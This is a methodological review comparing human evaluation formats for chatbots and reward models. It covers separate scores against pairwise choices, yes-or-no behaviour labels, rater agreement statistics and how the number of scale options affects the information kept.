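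The full results show what the disagreements consisted of:

| | Choice: equal | Choice: response 1 | Choice: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of cases (7.8% plus 6.4%). In another 45.0%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Opposite winners therefore account for about a quarter of the reported disagreement.

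The scores were equal for 40.8% of pairs, which produced many of the ties. About 80% of responses scored above 4 and many got a perfect 7, so the scores of two good responses had little room to differ. Rounding may also have created ties. In a separate analysis of agreement, Bansal and colleagues averaged three workers' scores and rounded to a whole number. If they did the same here, a response averaging 5.67 would tie with one averaging 6.33.

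Reversals were about as common as in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment, which seems to reconcile the two studies. The last column shows that it doesn't quite:

| Answers compared | Same | Tie in one only | Opposite | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: two students, both choosing | 59% | 22% | 19% | 0.40 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: two students, both scoring | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0.38 |
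| Dsouza and Kovatchev: one student, scoring and choosing | 60% | 28% | 12% | 0.50 |
| Bansal and colleagues: different workers, scoring and choosing | 40.6% | 45.0% | 14.2% | about 0.2 |

The final kappa is calculated from the published percentages. It is low because frequent ties leave less room for reversals. If the workers' scores and choices had been unrelated, they would have favored opposite responses about 20% of the time, so 14.2% is a modest improvement. The students' scores and choices favored opposite responses 12% of the time, compared with about 32% expected by chance. Ties explain most of the gap between the headline numbers, but the students were also more consistent.

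The most likely reason is that Bansal and colleagues used different people for the two formats, so their 59.4% mixes the effect of changing the question with the effect of changing the rater. When they checked one worker's choices against the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point whenever only one side said "equal". By the same rule, agreement between the scores and the choices was 63.1%, so changing the format had no measurable effect beyond that of changing the raters. A small effect could still be hidden, because the 63.1% compares two group verdicts, which should be steadier than one person's. The same rule gives 70% agreement between two of Dsouza and Kovatchev's students using either format, and 74% for one student across both.

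Close scores also explain some of the inconsistency. The two responses' scores differed by an average of 1.58 points when the higher-scoring response was also chosen in the comparison, and by 1.28 points when the other response was chosen.

Still, Bansal and colleagues collected some explanations from workers that suggest people judge responses differently when they compare them. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". Neither response contained a blank. Workers who rated the responses separately gave the shorter one 4, 4 and 5. They gave 2, 1 and 2 to the other, a rambling story that broke the word limit and gave away the answer. Yet two of the three workers who saw the responses side by side chose the rambling one, and one explained that it "manages to make a riddle out of it". The workers who rated the responses separately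 had checked each one against the instructions. Those who compared them seem to have cared more about which was less dull, perhaps because neither had followed the instructions.

Generalising from such examples would be risky. According to the paper's abstract, people reward dense responses when scoring and accurate ones when comparing, which is nearly the opposite of what these examples suggest. In this case, though, asking "Does the response contain a blank?" would have exposed the failure in both responses.

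Bansal and colleagues also had workers score two responses side by side. For 58% of pairs, the preferences inferred from these scores differed from those inferred from separate scores. This is almost the same rate as for choices. The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see two responses together. That may be so, but without a second round of separate scores, we can't tell how much of the 58% is noise.

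### Whether each format favours models trained on it

If ratings and choices reward different things, a chatbot trained on one might look worse when judged by the other. Bansal and colleagues tested this by training one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its pairwise choices. For each of 553 new prompts, they generated 64 responses with Alpaca-7B and selected the one each reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers then judged the selected responses against those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using both ratings and pairwise choices.

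When people evaluated Alpaca-7B by choosing between responses, its win rate was 33.9% without a reward model, 39.2% with a reward model trained on ratings and 45.1% with one trained on choices. When people evaluated it by scoring responses, the reward model trained on ratings raised the win rate by 5.0 points and the one trained on choices raised it by 4.3. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours models trained on the same kind of data.

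The choice-trained model led by 5.9 points when people chose between responses, but the ratings-trained model led by only 0.7 points when people scored them. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of around four points. The human results therefore suggest that training on choices helped when people chose, but that the type of training data made no detectable difference when people scored.

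The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5 did the judging. In one such experiment, with a different kind of reward model, the ratings-trained version won 47.7% to 42.0% on scores and lost 43.9% to 47.3% on choices. The pattern persisted when the researchers converted the ratings into choices before training, so the training method wasn't the cause. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels. The result shows that its habits as a rater differed between formats and that the reward models learned them, which is some way from showing the same for people. (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also measures this kind of inconsistency in model raters.)

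### Scores and choices given in one sitting

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a study at the chip company Nvidia, found a different result with human labels. Paid raters saw a prompt with two responses and scored each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then compared the two responses by choosing one of six graded options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or a seventh for when neither response was valid. The researchers left out a tie option because they wanted raters to look harder for small differences. Three to five raters judged most pairs.

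The strength of preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. This is much higher than the 0.55 that Dsouza and Kovatchev found, but here the same people gave both answers minutes apart and would have wanted to be consistent. They also had both responses in front of them while scoring, so the scores weren't really separate judgements. The researchers then combined several raters' answers, which reduces noise. The 0.90 is therefore best seen as an upper limit on how well the two formats can match.

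Wang and colleagues also argue that choices pick up differences too small for a five-point scale. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference for one response. But this number is hard to interpret because, for each pair, they averaged only the three most similar answers and rounded the result. Raters had no tie option, so those who saw no difference might have picked one of the two "slightly better" options at random. If all five raters of a pair did this, at least three would always pick the same option. The three answers averaged would then be identical, and the pair would count as having a consistent preference. This would happen 62.5% of the time with four raters and 25% of the time with three, so random guessing alone could produce the 45.5% figure.

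Their agreement figures have a similar problem. Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw choices, in the same range as Dsouza and Kovatchev's results. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept only the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart. It reached 0.878 after they also removed the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. This filtering is sensible for training data, since a reward model learns little from pairs that people can't rank. But only the 0.489 is much use as a measure of how well people agree, because keeping the answers that agree and then measuring agreement would give a high figure for almost any question.

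Wang and colleagues' more useful result, about training, comes from testing their reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model should score the better of two responses higher. The scores date from October 2024, and only how they compare with one another matters here.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices, direction only | 91.5 |
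| Choices, strong preferences weighted more | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then choices by direction only | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Models trained on ratings and models trained on choices did about equally well on RewardBench, provided that the training used the strength of each choice. RewardBench is itself a test of comparison, so the models trained on choices should have scored higher if each format favoured its own kind of training data. Combining ratings and choices did slightly better than either alone, which suggests that the choices contained some information missing from the ratings. But the improvement over ratings alone was less than a point, and it came from the best of several variants.

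Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that preferences calculated from score differences were less effective than preferences collected by asking people directly for training a reward model that learns from comparisons. Two responses can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness even though most people would prefer one of them.

### Where comparing did raise agreement

The strongest recent case for comparing comes from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 specialists judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five specialists for each of three types of painting. They scored every painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, they compared pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities, choosing A, B or a tie.

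The researchers ranked the paintings separately for each expert and measured how similar the rankings were with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The average was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. The exception was brush technique in figure paintings, where the difference was negligible. An appendix reports higher agreement for comparisons in all 15 because it uses a different reference for the calculation.

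Much of this advantage probably comes from the amount of data. Each expert scored a painting once on each quality but compared it about 24 times. With only five possible scores, many of the 50 paintings in each group also tie, while two dozen comparisons can separate them. The advantage is smaller but still present in a fairer test, which converts the scores into choices on the same pairs that the experts compared. Kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was 0.373 for direct choices and 0.306 for choices inferred from scores, and direct choices did better in 12 of the 15 combinations. Practice might explain some of the remaining advantage, because the experts always rated the paintings first and so already knew them when they compared them.

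The comparisons produced higher agreement between experts but used their time less efficiently. They took about 108 hours, while the ratings took about seven. The rankings of two experts had an average correlation of 0.74 when based on comparisons and 0.62 when based on ratings. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the effect of averaging several raters, two experts' combined ratings would have a reliability of about 0.77. An hour of rating split between two experts would therefore do roughly as well as seven hours of comparing by one. Zhao and colleagues probably collected more comparisons than they needed, since a trial with a model rater suggested that the rankings settle with far fewer.

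Average scores ranged from 2.30 for the strictest expert to 3.65 for the most lenient, even though all of them could look at sample paintings for each score while they worked. Some of that range may reflect real differences between the paintings, because the three panels judged different ones. But any difference in strictness is a weakness in the ratings, and it matters more for yes-or-no questions than for rankings because it would directly affect the answers to "Is this a good painting?"

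Comparing helped most with overall quality and artistic conception, and least with colour. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalysed Shah and colleagues' crowdwork data, with results that fit this pattern. Direct choices departed more clearly from score-based ones in subjective tasks, such as rating taglines, than in factual ones. This doesn't show that direct choices are more reliable in subjective tasks, since comparing gave no clear advantage for taglines. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, average scores and pairwise results had a rank correlation of only about 0.45.

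*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a yes-or-no question. Professional translators marked specific errors in machine translations, which is more like answering many small questions about faults than giving one overall score. They did this with one translation at a time and with two side by side. In a third version, they only chose the better translation or declared a tie. The same three translators judged each item in all three versions. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for their agreement on which translation was better.

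| Texts | Errors, one translation | Errors, side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, all | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German, all | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Chinese to English, shortest third | 0.218 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| English to German, shortest third | 0.193 | 0.361 | 0.314 |
| Chinese to English, longest third | 0.202 | 0.171 | 0.208 |
| English to German, longest third | 0.231 | 0.285 | 0.165 |

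Simply choosing the better translation barely improved agreement overall. The only sizeable gain came when raters marked errors with both English-to-German translations in view, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that neither side-by-side method raised agreement significantly. They had collected the one-at-a-time judgements a year earlier for another purpose, so raters' experience or changed habits could explain part of any difference.

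The effect on which errors translators marked was much larger. When two translations of a text contained the same mistake in the same words, a translator working on one translation at a time who marked the mistake in one often missed it in the other. The marked words matched in only 27% of such cases for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. With the translations side by side, the figures were 68% and 79%. Some of this improvement may be due to the gap in time, because consistency also rose, to 47% and 64%, between translations that the translators had never seen together. A rater answering a yes-or-no question about a fault could likewise answer yes for one response and no for another that contains the same mistake.

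Plain choices raised agreement on short texts, which averaged 11 to 13 words. On the longest texts, they made almost no difference for Chinese to English and lowered agreement for English to German. Song and colleagues suggest that choosing between long texts is hard because the rater has to keep many qualities of both in mind. The groups were small, with 34 to 36 texts each for English to German. The longest group for that pair averaged 129 words, and many chatbot responses are longer.

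## Experiments that compare yes-or-no labels with pairwise choices between chatbots

Two experiments collected both yes-or-no answers and pairwise choices about the same chatbots, and their results seem at first to conflict. Pairwise choices usually separated the chatbots better in one experiment, while yes-or-no labels did so in the other. The chatbots were small and clumsy by today's standards, so their scores no longer matter, but the results are still useful for comparing the two methods.

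### Four related chatbots, judged five ways

Smith and colleagues studied four versions of one chatbot from Facebook AI Research. The main version, BlenderBot3B, had 2.7 billion parameters and a minimum response length of 20 tokens (word fragments). The other three each differed from it in one respect. One had no minimum length, one had 90 million parameters, and one was trained on Reddit posts but not fine-tuned on conversations. The researchers expected BlenderBot3B to be the best, so they counted a method as more sensitive if it gave BlenderBot3B a higher win rate.

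In the first method, a crowdworker chatted with both chatbots at once. After each message, the worker saw one response from each, picked the better one, and continued the conversation from there. In the second, workers read two finished conversations and chose the speaker they would rather talk to. The third was the same, except that each conversation was a chatbot talking to itself. In the other two methods, workers talked to a single chatbot and gave either yes-or-no labels or a final 1-to-5 rating.

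The pairwise questions covered preference, humanness and interestingness. Their wording came from an earlier project that had tested several phrasings. The table shows BlenderBot3B's win rates on preference.

| Method | Fine-tuning contrast | Length contrast | Size contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice at every turn | 93% | 74% | 49% |
| Choice between conversations with people | 70% | 77% | 56% |
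| Choice between conversations with itself | 66% | 82% | 55% |
| Yes-or-no label at every turn | 64% | 55% | 59% |
| Rating of the conversation from 1 to 5 | 71% | 58% | 60% |

Yes-or-no labels don't produce a win rate directly, because each worker judged one chatbot at a time. Smith and colleagues created one by resampling. They repeatedly drew ratings at random from two chatbots' results and counted how often BlenderBot3B's yes rate was higher. This win rate depends on the number of ratings in each draw. A slightly better chatbot will win a little over half of the draws when each contains a single conversation, and nearly all of them when each contains thousands.

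BlenderBot3B won 82% of the individual choices after the first turn. Smith and colleagues then counted each conversation as a win for the chatbot that had won more of its turns, which raised BlenderBot3B's win rate to 93%. The published turn-by-turn percentages are consistent with a total of 27 conversations, so the 93% is probably 25 wins out of 27, with a 95% confidence interval from about 77% to 98%. Smith and colleagues also left out the first turn for choices and the first two for labels after seeing that BlenderBot3B did worse on those turns, and this makes both methods look better than they otherwise would.

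Finally, the questions differed slightly. The pairwise question asked which response the worker would prefer in a long conversation, while the corresponding label was "engaging". Smith and colleagues treat the two as one measure and call the preference setting "engaging" in their published code.

### Why the yes-or-no labels did badly

None of this explains the gap on the fine-tuning contrast. Workers marked 71% of BlenderBot3B's later responses as engaging and only 50% of the Reddit chatbot's, so they could clearly tell the two apart. But they tended to give the same label to every response in a conversation. If each of four responses had an independent 71% chance of a mark, about 92% of conversations would have at least half of their responses marked. The actual share was 73%, close to the 71% expected if every worker marked either all four responses or none. Four labels from the same worker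 therefore gave little more information than one.

The choices showed much less of this pattern. If BlenderBot3B had won each of five choices independently 82% of the time, it would have won the majority in 96% of conversations, and it actually did so in 93%. Some of the blocks may reflect conversations that really were good or bad throughout, but a more likely cause is that some workers were stricter than others, a difference that cancels out when the same worker compares two chatbots.

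Smith and colleagues also split the ratings into blocks of 45 minutes of work and measured how much each method's win rates varied between blocks. Dividing BlenderBot3B's average lead over 50% by this spread gives a rough signal-to-noise ratio. For the fine-tuning comparison, the ratio is about 3.1 for choices at every turn and 0.8 for yes-or-no labels. For the length comparison, these ratios are 1.6 and 0.3, and the highest ratio is 3.3, for choices between conversations that the chatbots had with themselves. For the size comparison, neither turn-level method has a ratio above 0.4.

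The final 1-to-5 rating beat the yes-or-no labels on all three contrasts, even though the same workers gave both in the same conversations. This comparison, the best controlled in the experiment, suggests that asking at every turn doesn't help much when the question is as vague as whether a response is "engaging".

### The length effect

On the length contrast, preference for BlenderBot3B was between 74% and 82% with the three methods that showed workers both chatbots, but 55% and 58% with the two that showed only one. Smith and colleagues suggest that a difference in length is obvious when two responses are side by side and easy to miss otherwise. If workers tend to like longer responses, seeing both would make it easier to act on that preference. Workers' reasons fit this explanation, since those who chose BlenderBot3B often used words like "detailed" and "longer", while those who chose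 its rival wrote "simple", "short" and "direct".

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't settle it. Workers judging one chatbot did respond to the difference, marking 45% of BlenderBot3B's later responses as interesting, against 35% for the version without a minimum length. But the shares they marked as engaging were almost the same, at 71% and 70%. With about 68 conversations per chatbot and marks that came in blocks, the margin of error on that gap is around 15 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage of ten points.

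It is also unclear whether it is good for raters to notice length. A longer response may contain more useful information, so preferring it would reflect a real improvement. But raters may prefer longer responses even when the extra text adds nothing useful, in which case a developer who trusts the win rate will build a chatbot that pads its responses. Testing this would require responses with the same content at different lengths, which Smith and colleagues didn't have.

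### The size contrast, drift and worker hours

The size contrast probably doesn't show that yes-or-no labels work better, despite their 59% against 49% for pairwise choices. The 49% appears to come from 39 conversations, which gives a confidence interval of about 33% to 64%. The larger chatbot won 52% of individual choices after the first turn, and by Lee's formula, detecting so small an advantage would take about 6,600 votes. There may also have been no advantage to detect, since an earlier comparison of the two chatbots' conversations with themselves had found no significant difference. On the first turn, the larger chatbot won only 26% of choices, perhaps because it said hello less often.

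Yes rates and ratings also depended heavily on the day they were collected. Smith and colleagues suspect that the pool of crowdworkers changed from day to day, so they ran the single-chatbot methods on all four chatbots at the same time. This makes an absolute score much less useful to a developer, because a yes rate of 70% this month can't safely be compared with 65% last month unless raters judge the old chatbot again alongside the new one.

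Which method takes less work depends on how many chatbots and questions there are. Choices at every turn took an average of 5.7 hours of work for each question about each pair of chatbots, and choices between conversations took 6.0. The single-chatbot session took 4.4 hours per chatbot and covered all three questions. For one question about two chatbots, choices at every turn took less work, at 5.7 hours compared with 8.8 for two single-chatbot sessions. For three questions, they took 17.2 hours, while the single-chatbot sessions still took 8.8, although workers could presumably have made all three choices in one session as well.

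### Sixteen yes-or-no labels on 400 conversations

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, asked much more specific questions. Their method, ABC-Eval, has raters go through a conversation and say whether each chatbot response shows a given behaviour. The 16 behaviours include contradicting something the chatbot said earlier, ignoring what the user just said, getting a fact wrong, and reacting appropriately to someone's emotions.

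Undergraduates held 100 conversations with each of four chatbots, averaging about 30 messages counting both sides. Other people then judged these conversations in four ways. They applied the behaviour labels, rated each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, rated each whole conversation from 1 to 5 on the same qualities, and compared pairs of whole conversations on those qualities. In the comparisons, they could answer "neither" if they couldn't tell the two conversations apart.

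In Finch and colleagues' first pilot of the behaviour labels, raters handled between four and nine labels at once and agreement was poor, with an alpha of 0.18. After the researchers split the work into eight smaller tasks, alpha rose to 0.49. Part of the rise came from better-educated raters, but among graduate-level raters alone alpha still rose from 0.39 to 0.50. The researchers then wrote three training conversations for each task, with correct answers and explanations. Raters could continue only if they made mistakes on at most one or two responses in the third conversation. Most Mechanical Turk workers failed, so the researchers used 125 experienced raters whom an annotation company had picked for good past work. They describe this training only for the behaviour labels, and they took the definitions of the eight qualities unchanged from an earlier survey.

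Raters agreed more on most behaviour labels than on most of the ratings and choices. Agreement was about the same for ratings and choices, except on overall quality, where raters agreed more when choosing the better of two conversations than when scoring one. Agreement on labels for rare behaviours, such as insulting the user, had very wide confidence intervals.

Finch and colleagues also tested how well each judgement predicted the undergraduates' own opinions of the conversations. Behaviour labels generally did better than ratings of similar qualities, and pairwise choices did worst. Errors of common sense and failures of empathy, relevance and consistency were among the strongest predictors. Together, the behaviour labels also explained more of the undergraduates' verdicts than any other method. Sixteen labels can fit the data more closely than seven qualities by chance, but the labels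 also generally did better when tested individually.

### How many differences each method found

Finch and colleagues compared four chatbots, which make six pairs, and counted for each label how many pairs differed significantly at the 5% level. The counts ranged from 0 to 6 for behaviour labels and from 0 to 2 for pairwise choices. The table groups the behaviours with the qualities they most resemble. Its last row gives totals for all labels, including those not listed.

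| Quality | Yes-or-no behaviour labels | Rating of each response | Rating of conversation | Choice between conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | contradicts itself 5, repeats itself 3, contradicts the user 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Information | wrong fact 6, correct fact 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Emotional understanding | lacks empathy 5, shows empathy 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Relevance | ignores the user 2, irrelevant 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
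| All labels | 53 of 96 (55%) | 26 of 48 (54%) | 18 of 48 (38%) | 6 of 48 (13%) |

Overall, rating each response detected almost the same share of differences between chatbots as the yes-or-no labels did, and at the stricter 1% significance level both detected 46%. The labels' advantage over pairwise choices therefore seems to come from judging every response, with the yes-or-no format adding little overall. The format may still help with particular qualities. The labels did better than ratings on emotional understanding, though slightly worse on relevance.

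The statistical tests also favoured the methods that judged every response. Finch and colleagues gave each method 32 conversations per chatbot, or 32 pairs of conversations for the pairwise choices, but 32 conversations contain about 480 chatbot responses. The tests for the behaviour labels compared proportions of responses, as though all 480 were independent. On that assumption, they have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in some behaviour from 5% of responses to 11%. By Lee's formula, 32 choices give the same chance of detecting a preference only if one chatbot wins about 79% of the time.

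Responses from the same conversation aren't fully independent. A chatbot that has lost track of the conversation may ignore the user five times in a row. If labels within a conversation had a correlation of 0.1, the 480 responses would provide about as much information as 200 independent ones, and some of the reported differences might no longer be statistically significant.

A label can also separate two chatbots without showing which is better. The label for whether a response introduces a new topic separated five of the six pairs, but changing the subject can be good or bad. The two labels for factual knowledge found more differences than almost any others but poorly predicted how much the undergraduates liked the conversation. Two chatbots can differ a great deal in how often they mention facts and still be about equally pleasant to talk to, in which case the pairwise choices should show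 no difference.

### What each judgement costs

Labeling conversations took longer than comparing them. After Finch and colleagues dropped the less useful labels, applying the remaining ones took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, while comparing took 4.4 minutes. The paper reports both as times per dialogue, but its cost estimates assume 200 comparisons for the 400 conversations, so the 4.4 minutes must cover a pair.

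| Task | Minutes | Answers | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 yes-or-no labels on every response | 25.6 | about 240 | 6 |
| Eight ratings of every response | 19.9 | about 120 | 10 |
| Eight ratings of a whole conversation | 2.8 | 8 | 21 |
| Eight choices between two conversations | 4.4 | 8 | 33 |

Single yes-or-no answers were by far the quickest to give, taking about a fifth as long as a pairwise choice, but ABC-Eval needs a great many of them. At $20 an hour, the final labels for all 400 conversations would cost about $2,020, and the comparisons about $290.

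These figures change the sensitivity result. Labelling 32 conversations from each of two chatbots takes about 16 hours. In the same time, raters could make about 220 comparisons, which would lower the win rate needed for a 90% chance of detecting a difference from 79% to 61%. The researchers wouldn't need many more conversations, since 32 from each chatbot can form 1,024 different pairs. But, as Smith and colleagues warn about their own comparisons, reusing a few conversations makes the result depend on whether they are typical.

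Finch and colleagues think that a 1-to-5 rating of the whole conversation may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality. They think developers should use behaviour labels alongside overall judgements, rather than in place of them, to find out what is going wrong.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Most of the conflict disappears when choices made at every turn are separated from choices between whole conversations. The 93% in Smith and colleagues' fine-tuning contrast came from choices made at every turn. Finch and colleagues did not test this method, explaining that a fair comparison of two responses needs the same conversation leading up to both, which finished conversations can't provide. Smith and colleagues solved this problem by having both chatbots reply live to the same worker.

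Both experiments asked workers to choose between whole conversations, and this method was often weak in both. On the fine-tuning contrast, workers who read two conversations with people gave BlenderBot3B 70% for preference, 54% for humanness and 59% for interestingness. The yes-or-no labels gave 64%, 62% and 60%. On this contrast, which wasn't about length, choosing between whole conversations did no better overall than labelling. Smith and colleagues think that a nonsensical reply is obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation but easier to overlook for someone reading it afterwards.

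The yes-or-no questions were also very different. Workers had to decide for themselves what counted as "engaging", and the blocks of marks suggest that their thresholds varied widely. "Contradicts something it said earlier" required much less interpretation, and Finch and colleagues' raters had practised on examples that showed what qualified. Either the more specific question or the practice could have made the labels more consistent, and it is unclear from the experiment which mattered more.

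The raters also differed. Smith and colleagues' workers went through fairly light checks and judged chatbots they were talking to, while Finch and colleagues' raters had to pass a test that most crowdworkers failed and read other people's conversations. ABC-Eval's labels also took several times as long as the comparisons, so its result partly reflects the extra time. Neither experiment shows whether yes-or-no labels or pairwise choices are more sensitive when everything else is equal.

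### Evidence from newer chatbots

Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with current assistants. The closest study is a small pilot in *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from emotional conversations between people and chatbots. The participants had answered yes-or-no questions about what they wanted from each response, such as whether it should ask a follow-up question, and had made pairwise choices among three versions of it. Three outside raters then read seven of the conversations and tried to predict those answers.

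The raters agreed with one another on 74.6% of the yes-or-no questions (kappas from 0.38 to 0.51) and 57.6% of the choices (kappas from −0.02 to 0.23). The same people judged the same conversations turn by turn in both formats, which removes several of the earlier problems. But the raters were guessing somebody else's wishes, and it may be easier to guess whether a person wanted a follow-up question than which of three decent responses they liked best. One rater had been the original participant in one of the conversations and, weeks later, matched 80.5% of their own yes-or-no answers but only 60% of their own choices. Because this result comes from a single conversation, it is only weak evidence that the choices were unstable even for the person who had made them.

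Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, also came to favour a yes-or-no question for judging whether a chatbot's next message was a reasonable continuation of a conversation. They tried several formats in a paid pilot before using the question on messages from GPT-5 and other models. Raters struggled to rank one reasonable message above another, and the researchers concluded that forced comparisons add noise and reduce agreement. This is to be expected when both messages are equally reasonable, and it doesn't mean that comparisons are noisy in general. The raters also saw a human-written message while judging the chatbot's, so their yes-or-no answers weren't judgements of one message in isolation.

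Better chatbots create a problem for behaviour labels because they make fewer errors to count. Finch and colleagues found errors of common sense in about 15–20% of responses. In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) used GPT-4.1 to apply a subset of the ABC-Eval labels to about 36,000 conversations in six languages between chatbots and a model playing the user. False information was one of the few problems the stronger chatbots still had, and the best of them produced it in only 2.7% of conversations.

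As in the earlier worked example, comparing chatbots takes far more data when nearly all the answers to a yes-or-no question are the same. If one chatbot has a fault in 15% of cases and another has it twice as often, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 120 independent cases from each. If the lower rate is 2.7%, it takes about 830. One way to ask harder questions is to use checklists written for each prompt, as some developers now do.

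### What a clean test would hold fixed

A fair experiment would use pairs of responses to the same conversation and a question about one named quality, such as whether the response contradicts the user. Raters with the same training would be assigned at random to three groups. The first group would see one response at a time and answer yes or no. The second would see both responses and choose the one that contradicts the user less, with an option for no difference. The third would see both and answer yes or no for each. Comparing the first and third groups would show the effect of seeing a second response, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of the answer format. The experiments by Smith and colleagues and by Finch and colleagues cannot separate these two effects.

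Some pairs should have a fault planted in one response, so that there is a right answer, and others should differ only in length. Raters should see some items twice, as a baseline for consistency. The analysis should treat answers from the same rater or conversation as related. It should also compare the methods after equal hours of work, because in the ABC-Eval study, labeling took several times as long as making pairwise choices for the same number of conversations.

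## How the number of answer options changes agreement and signal

The experiments by Smith and colleagues and by Finch and colleagues varied both the kind of question and the number of answers raters could give. Three numbers are easy to confuse: the number of possible answers about one response (yes and no, or the grades 1 to 5), the number of possible answers about a pair (A, B and perhaps "tie"), and the number of responses a rater sees at once. Raising any of them changes how much a judgement can reveal. It also changes how often two raters agree, even if their opinions of the responses stay the same.

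### What a coarse scale leaves out

Suppose raters' impressions of a chatbot's responses follow a normal distribution and a researcher wants to estimate the average. Ideally raters would report each impression exactly. In practice they report only which of a few groups it falls into, and all the impressions in a group look the same. Cox (1957) worked out how to place the boundaries between groups so as to keep as much information as possible. *Optimal Grouping Criteria*, a text on gauges for sorting factory parts, gives these results:

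| Answer options | Best boundaries, in standard deviations from the average | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 64% |
| 3 | −0.61 and 0.61 | 81% |
| 4 | −0.98, 0 and 0.98 | 88% |
| 5 | −1.24, −0.38, 0.38 and 1.24 | 92% |
| 7 | −1.61, −0.87, −0.28, 0.28, 0.87 and 1.61 | 96% |

100 yes-or-no answers estimate the average about as precisely as 64 exact reports would. Adding a third option raises that equivalent to about 81 exact reports, a fourth to 88 and a fifth to 92.

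Max (1960) reached the same numbers in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, a paper on converting signals to digital form. Replacing every value with the average of its group leaves a squared error of 36% of the original variance with two groups and 8.0% with five. With five evenly spaced levels, the error is only slightly higher, at 8.2%.

It matters much more whether the scale as a whole suits the responses. For a yes-or-no question with its threshold t standard deviations from the average, the share of information kept is

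φ(t)² / [Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t))]

where φ(t) is the height of the normal curve at t. If 84% of answers are yes, the share is 44%. If 98% are yes, it is about 12%. Longer scales have the same problem. If half of a chatbot's responses get a 5, 45% get a 4 and only 5% get anything lower, the five-point scale keeps about 73%, less than a well-placed scale with three options.

### Why extra grades may not help

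These calculations assume that extra grades add no noise, but a rater who knows whether a response is acceptable may still waver between a 3 and a 4. Information falls with the square of the noise in raters' impressions, so if using five grades instead of two raises that noise by 20%, the advantage disappears (0.92 / 1.2² = 0.64).

Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, simulated this trade-off. They gave each simulated person a true score, added noise, and recorded the result on scales with 2 to 100 options. When the noise didn't depend on the number of options, longer scales tracked the true scores better, but the gains levelled off between 5 and 10 options. When the noise grew with the number of options, the best number of options was 7, 5 or 4, depending on how quickly the noise grew.

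In the simulation, two options were never best, even in the harshest condition. But Sun and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, the rates at which noise grew, so the optimum of 4 to 7 options depends on those assumptions. Their simulated raters also shared the same boundaries between grades. Real raters differ in strictness, which adds noise at every scale length.

Survey experiments don't agree on a best scale length either. Preston and Colman found that seven-point scales worked best and that reliability tended to fall beyond ten points, while Chang found lower reliability with six points than with four. Lee and Paek found little difference between four, five and six points, but results worsened from three points to two. Haslbeck and colleagues, however, randomly assigned people to report their moods on a seven-point scale or a slider, and the slider answers correlated more strongly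 with separate measures of mental health problems. Most of this research asked people about their own feelings and traits, which they know better than a crowdworker knows the quality of an unfamiliar response.

The number of grades also affects agreement in a way that has nothing to do with the raters. Suppose two raters' impressions have a correlation of 0.5, and each rater uses all the available answers equally often:

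| Answer options | Raw agreement | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 67% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Five grades | 32% | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Raw agreement and ordinary kappa both fall by about half when raters use five grades instead of two, because a 4 and a 5 count as a disagreement. Weighted kappa, which here penalizes disagreements by the square of the gap between grades, rises because five grades preserve more of what the raters have in common. A developer who replaces a five-point scale with a yes-or-no question could therefore report that agreement doubled even though the raters were no more consistent.

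An "unsure" option can work as a third grade, but only if raters use it for borderline responses and use it often. The best boundaries for three options put 46% of answers in the middle. If raters choose "unsure" 10% of the time, the share of information kept rises only from 64% to 70%.

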